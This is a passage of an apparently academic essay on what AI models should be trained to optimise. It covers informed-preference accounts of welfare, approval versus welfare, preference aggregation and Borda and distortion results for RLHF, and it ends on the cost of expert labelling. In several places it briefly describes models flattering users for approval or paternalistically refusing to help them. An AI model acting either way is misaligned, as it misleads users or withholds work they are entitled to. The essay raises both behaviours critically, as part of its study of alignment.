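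The carer is the hardest case. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum to point out that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. If the carer wants only sleep tips, they fully satisfy her actual preference. Happiness can have the same problem, because people get used to bad conditions and may come to feel content in them. Only the list clearly implies that something is missing from her life, and it does so without taking her own view into account.

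Informed preference gives different results depending on why her wishes shrank. If she doesn't know that she could get a paid replacement for two days a month, learning about it may make her want it. But she may already know about it and have stopped caring. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that when oppressive surroundings change what people want, the new preferences may be no better or worse informed than the old ones. In that case, more facts can't determine which preferences to satisfy. The best reply is still clearer here than the best theory, because the model can mention the help in one sentence and she can ignore it.

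### What a fully informed person would want

Informed preference has attracted many philosophers because it corrects people's mistakes without replacing their values with someone else's. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, counts Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Harsanyi, Rawls and Peter Railton among those who developed or endorsed such accounts. Informed preference would also suit a developer, who could correct a user's false beliefs about the café without deciding what makes a life worthwhile.

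*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) builds the account up in stages, starting from the view that something is good for me if I desire it. This view fails when I want a drug without knowing its long-term effects, so we ask what I would desire if I knew them. But I could have this information without understanding it, or without knowing what it is like to live through the alternatives. The informed version of me therefore needs greater powers of understanding, experience of all the lives open to me, and the ability to choose effective means to my ends.

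By now my informed self is very different from me. If I am a labourer with little schooling, and my informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems, that self's wish for a hard problem is little evidence of what is good for me. Railton solved this in the 1986 essay *Facts and Values*, later reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, by treating the informed self as an adviser. My good is what my informed self would want me to want, on considering my actual situation. The adviser can love theorems and still recommend something else to me. This also helps with the grieving man. His informed self already knows about the ambulance, but could still want him not to hear about it yet.

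Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) contains two objections, which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review of the article. One is that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. An adviser who understands every way of living must have emotional capacities that I may lack. If I have no empathy, I may not care about what an empathetic adviser wants for me, much as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order the dessert that a chocolate lover recommends.

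The other objection is that no such adviser could exist. A life of close attention to other people and a life of cheerful obliviousness each require a different personality to appreciate fully. Someone able to appreciate both would have no stable personality from which to prefer one. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, also concludes that the approach is unworkable. The blogger Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, reconstructs the argument by considering two ways the adviser could gain the experience. If the adviser lives the lives one after another and remembers them, the earlier lives change how the later ones feel. A simple village life is different for someone who remembers being a film star. If the adviser forgets each life before starting the next, the judgements made during each life may conflict, with no way to decide between them.

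Both objections assume that complete information is required. Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept an account based on everything a person is *capable* of knowing, and Gwern replies to Sobel that an adviser who sometimes makes mistakes could still be useful. Most questions people ask a model require much less information. The woman with the café plan needs to know the rent, how many customers a café of that size can serve and how it would feel to lose the money, but she doesn't need to have lived as a film star. The objections are more serious for questions such as whether to have children or join a monastery, where the choice changes the person who would judge it.

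Shemmer raises a different difficulty. The account has no rule for turning the adviser's own desires into advice for someone else. A cruel adviser might want me to suffer. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the account circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for me, which is what the account is supposed to define. My informed self might also undergo a religious conversion that is consistent with the facts but doesn't follow from them. That self may want me to convert too, yet I would have no good reason to. People who estimate what a user "would want if informed" have the same problem, and will probably rely on their own ideas of what is sensible.

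Philosophers also dispute whether informed preference could be W at all. David Enoch has argued that improving a procedure makes sense only when there is an independent fact for it to get right. We change a watch's battery so that it shows the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. By analogy, if we correct people's desires before trusting them, we must think that the desires are evidence of some independent good. Informed preference would then be a very good costly label, Y, and W would be something else. Sobel replies that the purpose of information is simply to make sure that the preference is about the real option. Careful ice cream tasters cleanse their palates between flavours, although nobody thinks there is a correct favourite for them to discover. If I want to marry someone because I wrongly imagine we are compatible, I want a marriage that isn't on offer. Sobel's reply seems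 adequate for most advice. In practice, either view would have an evaluator supply the facts and find out what the person chooses, and the two would disagree only about people like the grass-counter.

### Why aim at welfare instead of approval

The café case suggests that developers should train models for people's benefit and not for their approval. As a general argument this needs three premises:

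1. What people approve of and what benefits them are often different.
2. Developers are responsible for whether their models benefit people.
3. Developers can estimate welfare well enough for it to be a better target than approval.

**Approval and welfare diverge.** Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply once, but repeating it for weeks can keep the user from facing the situation, even though each reply gets a good rating. Anderson and colleagues limit their claim to personal guidance, where a reply can change what someone believes or decides after the conversation ends. They think immediate preference is a reasonable objective for summarising, coding and looking things up, where the user can soon see whether the answer works. They also accept much of the obvious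 objection that adults usually know what they need, and that models trained on preferences are useful and pleasant for this reason. The premise is convincing in this limited form, and how often approval and welfare diverge is an empirical question.

**Developers are responsible for whether a model benefits its users.** Anderson and colleagues compare models with mentors and therapists, whom people trust because they will say unwelcome things. But people choose their mentors, and most chatbot users did not ask for one. A company that trains its model on a theory of the good life may be imposing contested values on millions of people. It may also be paternalistic, interfering with people's choices for their own good.

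Anderson and colleagues respond by making the well-being mode optional. The user picks one of three roles: a concierge carries out requests, a collaborator thinks the problem through with the user, and a coach challenges the user when it matters. When the model disagrees, it gives a short reason based on the user's own goals or on the evidence. The user can override the model or change roles at any time, and providers disclose what each mode is trained to achieve. Anderson and colleagues admit that this doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and screen layout still steer people. They want outside scrutiny of those choices too.

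The proposal deals with the complaint about imposed values better than it helps the people in the examples. Someone who wants praise for a café plan is unlikely to select the coach, and the carer no longer wishes for the changes a coach would encourage. Anderson and colleagues partly address this by having the model watch for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, point them out, and ask whether the user would like a different mode. Someone still has to decide what the default mode does, and a default trained on approval also steers people. Paternalism is also a much stronger objection to some replies than to others. Telling the café's owner that the rent is too high leaves her free to open it, but refusing to help would take a decision away from her.

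**Welfare can be estimated well enough.** Critics say that follow-up surveys are noisy, sparse and intrusive. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement is difficult, and call for voluntary follow-ups that collect as little data as possible. They add that the current alternative is to train on measures such as engagement, which nobody audits even though they also affect people's lives in the long run.

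That alone doesn't establish the premise, since a noisy estimate of the right thing can be a worse target than a precise measure of something close to it. Suppose approval identifies the better of two replies 90% of the time on practical questions and 40% of the time on personal ones, while a welfare estimate does so 70% of the time on both. If 80% of prompts are practical, approval is right on 80% of all prompts and the welfare estimate on 70%. But if choosing well matters five times as much on a personal question, the weighted figures are 62% and 70%. Using approval for practical questions and the welfare estimate for personal ones raises the weighted figure to 79%. With numbers like these, the premise would be true of personal guidance and false of coding help, which fits the scope Anderson and colleagues chose.

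### Whether one number is enough

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a more basic objection to every candidate that turns a person's values into a single number. In their example, a person must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may have no preference between the two without regarding them as equally good. One way to tell is to improve one option slightly. If the options were exactly equal, an extra hundred dollars a year in the new country would make the person choose it, so someone who still can't choose has a gap in their preferences.

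A utility function can't represent such a gap, because it gives every option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Completeness was the first of the four conditions under which Whitfill and Slocum could represent preferences between models as an average score, so a person with such gaps has no W of the required kind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people have incomplete preferences.

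Defenders of utility functions reply that incomplete preferences are irrational because they leave people open to exploitation. Suppose A+ is slightly better than A, and you can't compare B with either. You hold A+ and agree to swap it for B, since you don't prefer A+ to B. Then you agree to swap B for A, which is worse than the A+ you started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to the philosopher Elliott Thornley's answer, that you can avoid the loss by refusing any option worse than one you have already turned down. Having given up A+, you wouldn't accept A, and your preferences could stay incomplete.

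Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' other main argument is that people build their preferences from reasons and values such as honesty, beauty or health. In their model, a person judges the options by each relevant value, combines the judgements as far as they can in that situation, and then decides. In narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people are willing to trade one value against another, and a single score works well enough. But the trade-offs people make in one setting needn't hold in another, so a score learned from them may not apply to a person's life as a whole.

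They conclude that an assistant should follow norms that fit its role. In their view, a good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants. It acknowledges when a choice is hard and helps the person decide without pushing them towards one option. It puts a person's values ahead of passing requests that conflict with them, and it respects other people. Following these norms leads to sensible responses to the three users. The assistant puts the woman's wish for a successful café before her wish for praise. It gives the carer information about her options and leaves the decision to her.

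But this may not remove the need for a score. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest training assistants on human judgements of how well they meet the norms. Reinforcement learning would turn those judgements into numbers and maximise the average, so the same mathematics would apply with "how well the reply fits the role" in place of W. People would also need some basis for choosing the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want those affected to agree on them, and the effect on people's lives would presumably be a large part of that discussion.

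#### Comparisons without a complete ranking

Incomplete preferences also leave many comparisons intact. Suppose we score a reply separately on several goods, writing wₖ for its score on good k, and accept a whole range Λ of ways to weight them. For each set of weights λ in the range,

$$W_\lambda(x,y)=\sum_k \lambda_k\, w_k(x,y).$$

One reply is better than another if it scores higher under every set of weights in Λ. If the order of two replies depends on the weights, they are unranked. The table below gives invented scores for four replies to the grieving man. The last two columns give the totals with 30% and 70% of the weight on comfort and the rest on truth.

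| Reply | Comfort | Truth | Comfort at 30% | Comfort at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There was nothing you could have done" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| A bare medical answer | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Company, with an honest answer if he wants it | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| "Please contact a professional" | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

The totals change in a straight line between the two columns, so checking both ends is enough. Offering company and honesty scores higher than false comfort throughout the range, and all three of the other replies score higher than the referral. Two of the six pairs are unranked, both involving the bare medical answer. Someone still has to set the range of weights, and a wider range ranks fewer pairs. If comfort could take more than about 71% of the weight, false comfort would no longer be clearly worse than company and honesty.

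The same test works for whole models, because each set of weights gives an ordinary policy value. One model is better than another if its value is higher under every set of weights. A commenter on Gwern's post applies a similar idea to informed preference. If some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and some would recommend another, we can treat the two lives as incomparable and still rank many other lives. Sobel's and Rosati's objections would then show that the ranking has gaps, which is much less damaging than showing that no ranking exists.

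Training is harder to adapt to multiple sets of weights than comparison is, because the usual algorithms need one number per response. A developer could train on the average over the accepted weights, but that would hide cases where the weights disagree about which response is better. A more faithful method would reward a response only for improvements that hold under every accepted set of weights, and would let the user decide where they disagree.

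### How developers describe benefit to users

Two leading developers have published long accounts of how their models should treat people. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes helpfulness as a balance of several considerations, including the user's immediate desires and their well-being. It says the company's model, Claude, should give weight to "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests." "Flourishing" sounds more like a list of goods, but the document's test for acceptable reliance is close to informed preference: whether the person would endorse it on reflection. When someone depends on Claude for emotional support, as the grieving man might, the document recommends that Claude give that support while caring about the other sources of support in the person's life.

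OpenAI first published its document, the Model Spec, in 2024 and has changed it substantially since, according to its *Our approach to the Model Spec*. Under the February 2025 version, the assistant should not sycophantically agree to everything. It may politely push back when a request "runs counter to the user's best interests", but should respect the user's final decision. This would allow criticism of the café plan, but not a refusal to help just because the plan is unwise. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance against replies that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model.

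Both documents are closer to the role norms of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues than to a definition of W, because they describe how an assistant should behave and leave the theory of welfare open. OpenAI has also started to measure how well models follow each of its principles, using a collection of difficult prompts described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Such a test can show whether a model flatters people, but neither company has published a rate for trading comfort against accuracy when a reply can't provide both.

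## Combining the welfare of many people

A reply can be good for one person and bad for another, but W is a single number, so it has to combine the welfare of everyone the reply affects. Let uᵢ(x, y) be the expected welfare that person i gets from response y to prompt x. The usual way to combine these values is a weighted sum:

$$W(x,y)=\sum_i a_i\,u_i(x,y).$$

The weight aᵢ sets how much a gain to person i counts. Instead of a sum, W could, for example, equal the welfare of the worst-off person, which would appeal to someone who cares a lot about inequality. The best-known argument for the sum comes from the economist John Harsanyi.

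### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived the sum from conditions on how we rank prospects. A prospect gives each possible outcome a probability, so a policy's responses to a prompt form a prospect. The conditions are:

- For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person is complete, transitive and continuous, and it satisfies independence. Whitfill and Slocum place the same four conditions on preferences between models.
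- The overall ranking, which takes everyone into account, satisfies those four conditions too.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. *Ex-ante Pareto* is the name for this condition in *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*.

Any overall ranking that meets these conditions is the ranking by some weighted sum of individual utilities, with positive weights.

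An example with two people shows why the worst-off rule fails. Under that rule, an outcome that gives them 1 and 0 scores 0, as does one that gives them 0 and 1. A coin flip between these outcomes therefore has an expected score of 0, which is worse than a certain 0.4 for each person. But the coin flip gives each person an expected 0.5, so it is better for both, and the rule violates the Pareto condition. We could instead score the coin flip by the lower of the two expected values, which is 0.5. But then a mixture of two outcomes that each score 0 is better than either of them, which violates independence. Some critics would give up independence here because flipping a coin seems fairer than handing the benefit to one person, but anyone who agrees with them can't use the theorem.

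#### Comparing gains to different people

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Each person's utility scale has an arbitrary unit, so we can multiply one person's numbers by ten, divide that person's weight by ten, and get the same overall ranking. "Equal weights" is therefore meaningful only if all the scales share a unit, which requires that we can compare one person's gain with another's. Harsanyi's conditions don't settle whether we can.

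Harsanyi's later dictionary entry, *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), separates two kinds of comparison. Summing welfare requires us to compare differences, such as which of two friends would gain more from a spare concert ticket, while the worst-off rule requires us to compare levels, such as which friend's life is going worse. Harsanyi thought we could estimate both by assuming that the same psychological laws govern everyone and that differences in taste come from differences in genes, education and experience. We know little about those laws and will often be wrong about people from other backgrounds, but Harsanyi thought a mistaken judgement could still be meaningful. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* also defends such comparisons, using the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice as a common unit. This unit works much better for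 felt happiness than for a list of goods.

Amartya Sen raised a different objection, that the utilities in the theorem may not measure welfare. They represent how a person ranks gambles, and a cautious person's utility might grow like the square root of their welfare. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, traces the dispute to whether such utilities indicate the size of gains or only their order. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) defend the theorem's relevance to utilitarianism. We can avoid part of the dispute by defining uᵢ as expected welfare, but we then have to assume that a 50% chance of 0.8 is exactly as good for a person as a certain 0.4.

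### Frequent users and people outside the conversation

The policy value averages W over prompts, so people who send more prompts have more influence on it. Suppose one person sends 200 prompts a week and twenty others send five each. A change to the model raises the score of each reply to the frequent user by 0.01 and lowers the score of each reply to the others by 0.015. The weekly total rises by 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the policy value goes up even though twenty of the twenty-one people are worse off.

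If the scores measure welfare and the effects of separate replies add up, this is the right result for someone who accepts summing welfare across people, because the frequent user gained more than the others lost. If user ratings replace W, the frequent user has forty times the influence of anyone else only because they typed more. A developer can remove this effect by averaging over each person's replies first and then over people. Neither method gives any weight to people who don't use the model, some of whom may avoid it because it works badly in their language.

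Many replies also affect people who never see them. Suppose a landlord asks for a letter that will frighten a tenant into leaving without proper notice. The letter might be worth +0.3 to the landlord and −0.8 to the tenant. W is then +0.3 if it covers only the landlord and −0.5 if it covers both. The landlord's rating contains no information about the tenant's loss. W should add these effects, not average them, because a reply that helps two people equally does twice as much good as a reply that gives the same help to only one of them.

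### When the majority prefers the worse reply

Often many people send the same prompt and the model can't tell them apart. W(x, y) is then their average welfare, and the reply with the lower average can win a vote between two replies.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose response A gives advice on the application essay and response B explains the grant. The table shows invented welfare scores for two populations. In the second, most students badly need help with the essay, and the low-income students already know about the grant.

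| | Share of users | Welfare from A | Welfare from B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Population 1** | 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| | 40% | 0.1 | 0.9 | B |
| Average | | **0.40** | **0.66** | A wins 60% |
| **Population 2** | 60% | 0.9 | 0.1 | A |
| | 40% | 0.5 | 0.6 | B |
| Average | | **0.74** | **0.30** | A wins 60% |

If everyone reliably picks the reply that is better for them, both populations produce the same votes. A reward model fitted to either set gives A a reward that is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher than the other reply's. If the policy initially gives each reply half the time, training with β = 4 raises A's share to 84%. This lowers average welfare from 0.53 to 0.44 in the first population and raises it from 0.52 to 0.67 in the second.

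More votes wouldn't help, because the two populations differ only in something that votes don't record. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that even with unlimited comparisons, no learning algorithm can always rank responses by their average welfare.

### What a reward model learns from people who disagree

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences annotators' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they received. They proved that, with hidden context, a reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, a score used in voting. A response's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

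Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. They assume unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any number. At the best fit, the average win rate that the model predicts for each response equals its actual average win rate:

$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big],\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

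Here z is a random alternative. The right-hand side increases with r(y), so the response with the higher Borda count also has the higher reward.

This ranking agrees with average welfare if people's disagreements follow the same random pattern for every response. It fails when some responses divide people much more than others. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of user and three lengths of summary. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values them at 0, 1 and 4, and the third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each average 1.33 and the medium one averages 1, but the medium one has the highest Borda count. Halpern and colleagues note the classic criticism that this rule favours bland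 answers.

The Borda count also depends on which alternatives annotators see. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising one response's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They then estimated preferences from 1,519 questions in Pew opinion surveys. For 20% of the questions, some change in how often each option appeared would change the Borda ranking. A language model can easily produce this kind of imbalance by writing the same answer in twenty slightly different ways.

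Some developers replace split votes with the majority's choice before they fit the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the rule for combining preferences to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majority votes they win and ignores the size of each majority.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each response. They tested it on a dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Differences between responses explained 0.53 of the variation in scores on the combined data, compared with 0.89 and 0.77 on the separate halves. A drop like this can alert a developer that people are judging by different standards, but it doesn't show who has more at stake.

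### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad the loss can get. They define the distortion of a training method as the best achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare of the policy it produces, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 2 means that the method can lose half the achievable welfare. They make these assumptions:

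- Each person's welfare from each response lies between 0 and 1, on scales that we can compare.
- Each person chooses between responses y and z according to a Bradley-Terry formula of their own, with probability σ(κ(u(y) − u(z))) of choosing y. The sharpness κ is the same for everyone.
- The analysis covers one prompt at a time, with unlimited comparisons.

Gölz and colleagues write κ as β, but their β is unrelated to optimisation pressure. With κ = 5, a person picks the better of two replies 62% of the time if the gap between them is 0.1, and 99% if it is 1.

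The main bound is

$$\delta(\kappa)=\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

which is 1.08 for κ = 1 and close to κ/2 when κ is large.

| Method | Distortion | κ = 5 | κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least δ | ≥ 2.5 | ≥ 5.0 |
| Nash learning | Exactly δ | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| RLHF with no limit on KL | Above δ, at most δ² | 2.5 to 6.4 | 5.0 to 25 |
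| RLHF with a limit on KL | Can grow exponentially with κ | – | – |

The lower bound for all methods comes from a population with a small minority who have strong preferences. With κ = 5, suppose 4.8% of people get 1 from a special response and 0 from every other. The remaining 95.2% get 0 from the special response and 0.02 from each of the others. Every comparison then splits evenly, so no method can identify the special response from the votes, even though its average welfare is 0.048, about 2.5 times the others' 0.019. The minority's welfare gap is fifty times as large as the majority's, but it shifts their choices only about twenty times as much, because the probability of choosing a response can't exceed 100%.

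Some hesitation therefore helps, because people hesitate more when the gap between two replies is small. In the first population of students, A wins 60% of comparisons only if people almost always choose the reply they prefer. With κ = 5, the 60% who slightly prefer A would often pick B, and A would win 38%. A, the worse reply, wins the vote only when κ is above about 16.

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat on average in comparisons, without using a reward model. If there is no KL limit, this policy is the maximal lottery that *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proposes. The bound for Nash learning holds under any KL limit, provided we compare its policy with the best one within the same limit.

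RLHF does much worse in some cases with a KL limit. This can happen when nearly all comparisons involve a response that the starting model hardly ever gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but may rank the other responses wrongly, and the KL limit restricts training to choosing among those others. This example requires the comparisons to come from a very different mix of responses than the starting model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two mixes match.

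These bounds describe worst cases, and the ratio depends on where the welfare scale puts zero. If every reply in the minority example were worth 0.5 more to everyone, the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.06, but the loss in welfare would stay the same. The bounds still show that more data can't remove the problem.

Information about users can raise average welfare above what any single reply achieves. In the first population, a model given each student's group could reply with A to the 60% and B to the 40%, for an average of 0.72. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a training method for models that are given each user's groups, for example from account settings. The method achieves the bound δ for every group at once, even when groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, its distortion for the worst-off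 group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

### Which combined scores comparisons can support

Shirali and colleagues studied how to combine people's rewards when those rewards come from comparisons. Comparisons determine only the differences between a person's rewards, so adding a constant to all of one person's rewards should not change how the combination ranks the responses. They proved that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums (plus a constant) meet this requirement.

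The worst-off rule can pick a different option when we add a constant to one group's scores. In the first population of students, the lowest score is 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, so the rule picks B. If we add 1 to both of the 40% group's scores, that group makes the same choices as before, but the lowest scores become 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, so the rule picks A. Both averages rise by 0.4, so their order stays the same.

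Harsanyi drew this distinction between levels and differences. It rules out the worst-off rule only when the data consist entirely of comparisons. Someone who measured welfare on a common scale with a meaningful zero could still use the rule. Weighted sums also rely on a hidden comparison between people. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an annotator who answers decisively appears to have more at stake than a hesitant one, even if the reply matters equally to both.

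Shirali and colleagues take the plain average as the natural choice of weights, though they say that the choice is a social and policy question and that some policymakers may want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Whether a developer can learn the average depends on the data:

- **Anonymous comparisons** are not enough, however many there are.
- **Two comparisons from the same person**, linked together, allow the developer to estimate how much people disagree and to correct the training objective approximately.
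- **A label from every type of user on every pair** is enough to learn the best policy.

The last result uses a neat property of the Bradley-Terry formula. Let dᵤ be the difference between the rewards of two responses for type u. If we look only at pairs on which every type agrees,

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose } y_2)}{P(\text{all choose } y_1)}=\prod_u \frac{\sigma(d_u)}{\sigma(-d_u)}=e^{\sum_u d_u},$$

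so the unanimous votes reveal the sum of the differences. The drawback is that the developer throws away every pair on which people disagree. Shirali and colleagues proved that, with more than three types, any training loss that learns the policy directly and finds the right answer has to do this. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores, which uses all the data but costs more.

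The unanimous-vote method was tested on an 8-billion-parameter model with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The trained policy's ranking matched the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, up from 67.4% with ordinary DPO. The improvement is modest, and real users aren't labelled by type.

### Welfare as a linear function of a model's effects

Suppose a developer has managed to estimate each person's preferences separately. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, propose a way to combine them. They describe each reply by a fixed list of features, φ(x, y), and assume that person n's welfare is a weighted sum of those features, with weights θₙ. The model repeatedly chooses between two replies. Its impact is

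$$\psi=\mathbb{E}\big[\big(\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')\big)\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\big],$$

where p is the probability that it chooses y over y′. Person n's welfare, compared with choosing at random, is then the product θₙ · ψ.

In the college example, the features could be grant information and essay advice, so that B is (1, 0) and A is (0, 1). The 60% group has weights (0.5, 0.6) and the 40% group has weights (0.9, 0.1). A model that chooses B 90% of the time has an impact of 0.4 × (1, −1) = (0.4, −0.4). The 60% group loses 0.04 and the 40% group gains 0.32, so the average gain across everyone is 0.104.

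Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the achievable impacts form a convex shape with flat sides. Maximising a weighted sum of welfare is therefore a standard linear problem, even if the developer sets minimum levels of welfare for particular people. If nobody in the example may lose more than 0.02, the model can choose B only 70% of the time, and the average gain falls to 0.052. If nobody may lose anything, the model has to choose at random. Each minimum has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people it protects, so setting minimums is one way to show concern for the worst off while still maximising a weighted sum.

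When tested on preferences from 2,387 people who had compared chatbot replies, maximising average welfare and RLHF both left some people worse off than random choice would have. Setting a floor on each person's welfare prevented this but lowered the average, and most of that drop came from protecting a small number of people.

The framework depends on the assumption that welfare is linear in the features. This would be true by definition if every reply had its own feature, so the assumption restricts welfare only when the list of features is short. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested it by comparing how well versions with and without the square of each feature predicted held-out choices.

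| Choices about | Comparisons per person | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, with squares | Welfare lost if squares are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 480 | 87.8% | 89.1% | 1.1% |
| Food donations | 45 | 79.5% | 77.6% | 0.9% |
| Trolley problems | 69 | 60.1% | 58.6% | 1.7% |
| Chatbot replies | 57 | 74.5% | 77.3% | 4.0% |

The last column suggests that assuming linearity does little harm even where the assumption is wrong. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence. Adding squared terms clearly helped on kidney allocation, the only dataset with hundreds of comparisons per person, but the other datasets may have had too little data to detect a curve. On the trolley problems, the linear model's average penalty per choice was 1.005, worse than the 0.693 from predicting 50% every time, so that dataset provides little support for any model of individual preferences.

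The test also covers only choices between single options. A student who reads about the grant in one reply gains little from reading about it in nine more, but a linear model counts the full benefit all ten times. To detect this error, someone would have to follow the students and measure how they fared after many replies.

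## Expert judgement is expensive: estimating value from a few labels

A physician could review one reply about the blood pressure tablets in a few minutes, but a training run produces hundreds of thousands of replies, and paying physicians to review them all would cost millions of dollars. Developers can instead score every reply cheaply, pay experts to label a few, and use those labels to correct the scores.

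### What expert review of a training run would cost

Even a small training run needs many scores. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes training a model of about 4 billion parameters on math problems, with 128 prompts per step and eight responses to each. By step 460, when the researchers took the model they used, a program had scored about 471,000 responses. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a run with twice as many responses per step. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes medical training on a similar scale, in which an LLM judge grades 960 replies to health questions per batch.

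Experts are slow by comparison. For *MedPAIR* (2025), medical students and other trainees spent an average of 3.28 minutes annotating each exam-style question. The licensed physicians in *ProMedical* (2026) needed about 30 minutes to compare two replies.

Prices vary more than speeds. *ProMedical* paid $4 per comparison, or $8 an hour. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) valued clinicians' time at $100 an hour, and *Metric Match* (2026) puts oncologists' time at up to $500 an hour. An LLM judge costs far less. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), 4,740 gradings of medical answers cost $30.98, or about two-thirds of a cent each.

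The table applies these figures to a hypothetical medical run with 471,000 responses.

| Grader | Time per response | Total time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick reviewer, $100 an hour | 3.28 minutes | 26,000 hours | $2.6 million |
| Careful physician, $100 an hour | 15 minutes | 118,000 hours | $11.8 million |
| Careful oncologist, $500 an hour | 15 minutes | 118,000 hours | $59 million |
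| LLM judge | – | – | $3,100 |

Even at $4 per comparison, the run would cost nearly $1 million. The cost of legal advice can be calculated the same way, using a lawyer's hourly rate instead of the physician's.

The delay might be a bigger problem than the price. The model changes at every training step, so reviewers can't grade its responses in advance. With 1,024 responses per step, a hundred physicians would need about two and a half hours for each step, and all 460 steps would take 147 working days. The automatic grader in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese medical benchmark, made about 7,300 judgements an hour on one GPU. At 18 judgements per response, that is about 400 responses an hour, a hundred times as many as a careful physician could review.

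### When the expert is wrong

Expert labels also contain errors, which matter more as models improve. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with answers, from specialists. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average of under $3 per problem.

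The model's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. They then went back to the experts and found subtle errors in the original solutions. In every such case, the corrected solution matched the model's answer.

Suppose 4 of 50 reference answers are wrong. A model that gets everything right then scores 92%, while a model that gives the same answers as the experts, including the mistakes, scores 100%. Training on such labels would teach the model those mistakes, and collecting more labels from the same experts wouldn't help. These errors are part of the gap between W and Y.

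The physicists could settle each disagreement by redoing the calculation, but a physician reviewing advice about tablets usually has no calculation to redo. Checking only the disagreements also misses errors that the expert and the model share.

Experts disagree with each other too. In Shah and colleagues' study, two clinicians wrote separate grading criteria for each of 823 cases, and an LLM used each set to rank ten AI-written clinical notes per case. The two rankings agreed on roughly three-quarters of pairs for early versions of the note-writing system, and on about 70% for later, better versions. Shah and colleagues attribute the drop to the notes becoming more similar in quality. The company that makes the system funded the study, but there is a statistical reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere. Detecting a quality difference half as large takes about four times as many labels,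 so labelling gets more expensive as models improve.

### Correcting many cheap scores with a few labels

Suppose a developer wants to estimate V_Y, the average rating physicians would give a model's replies. The developer has the model write n replies and gets a cheap score for each. Physicians then rate a random sample of m of these replies.

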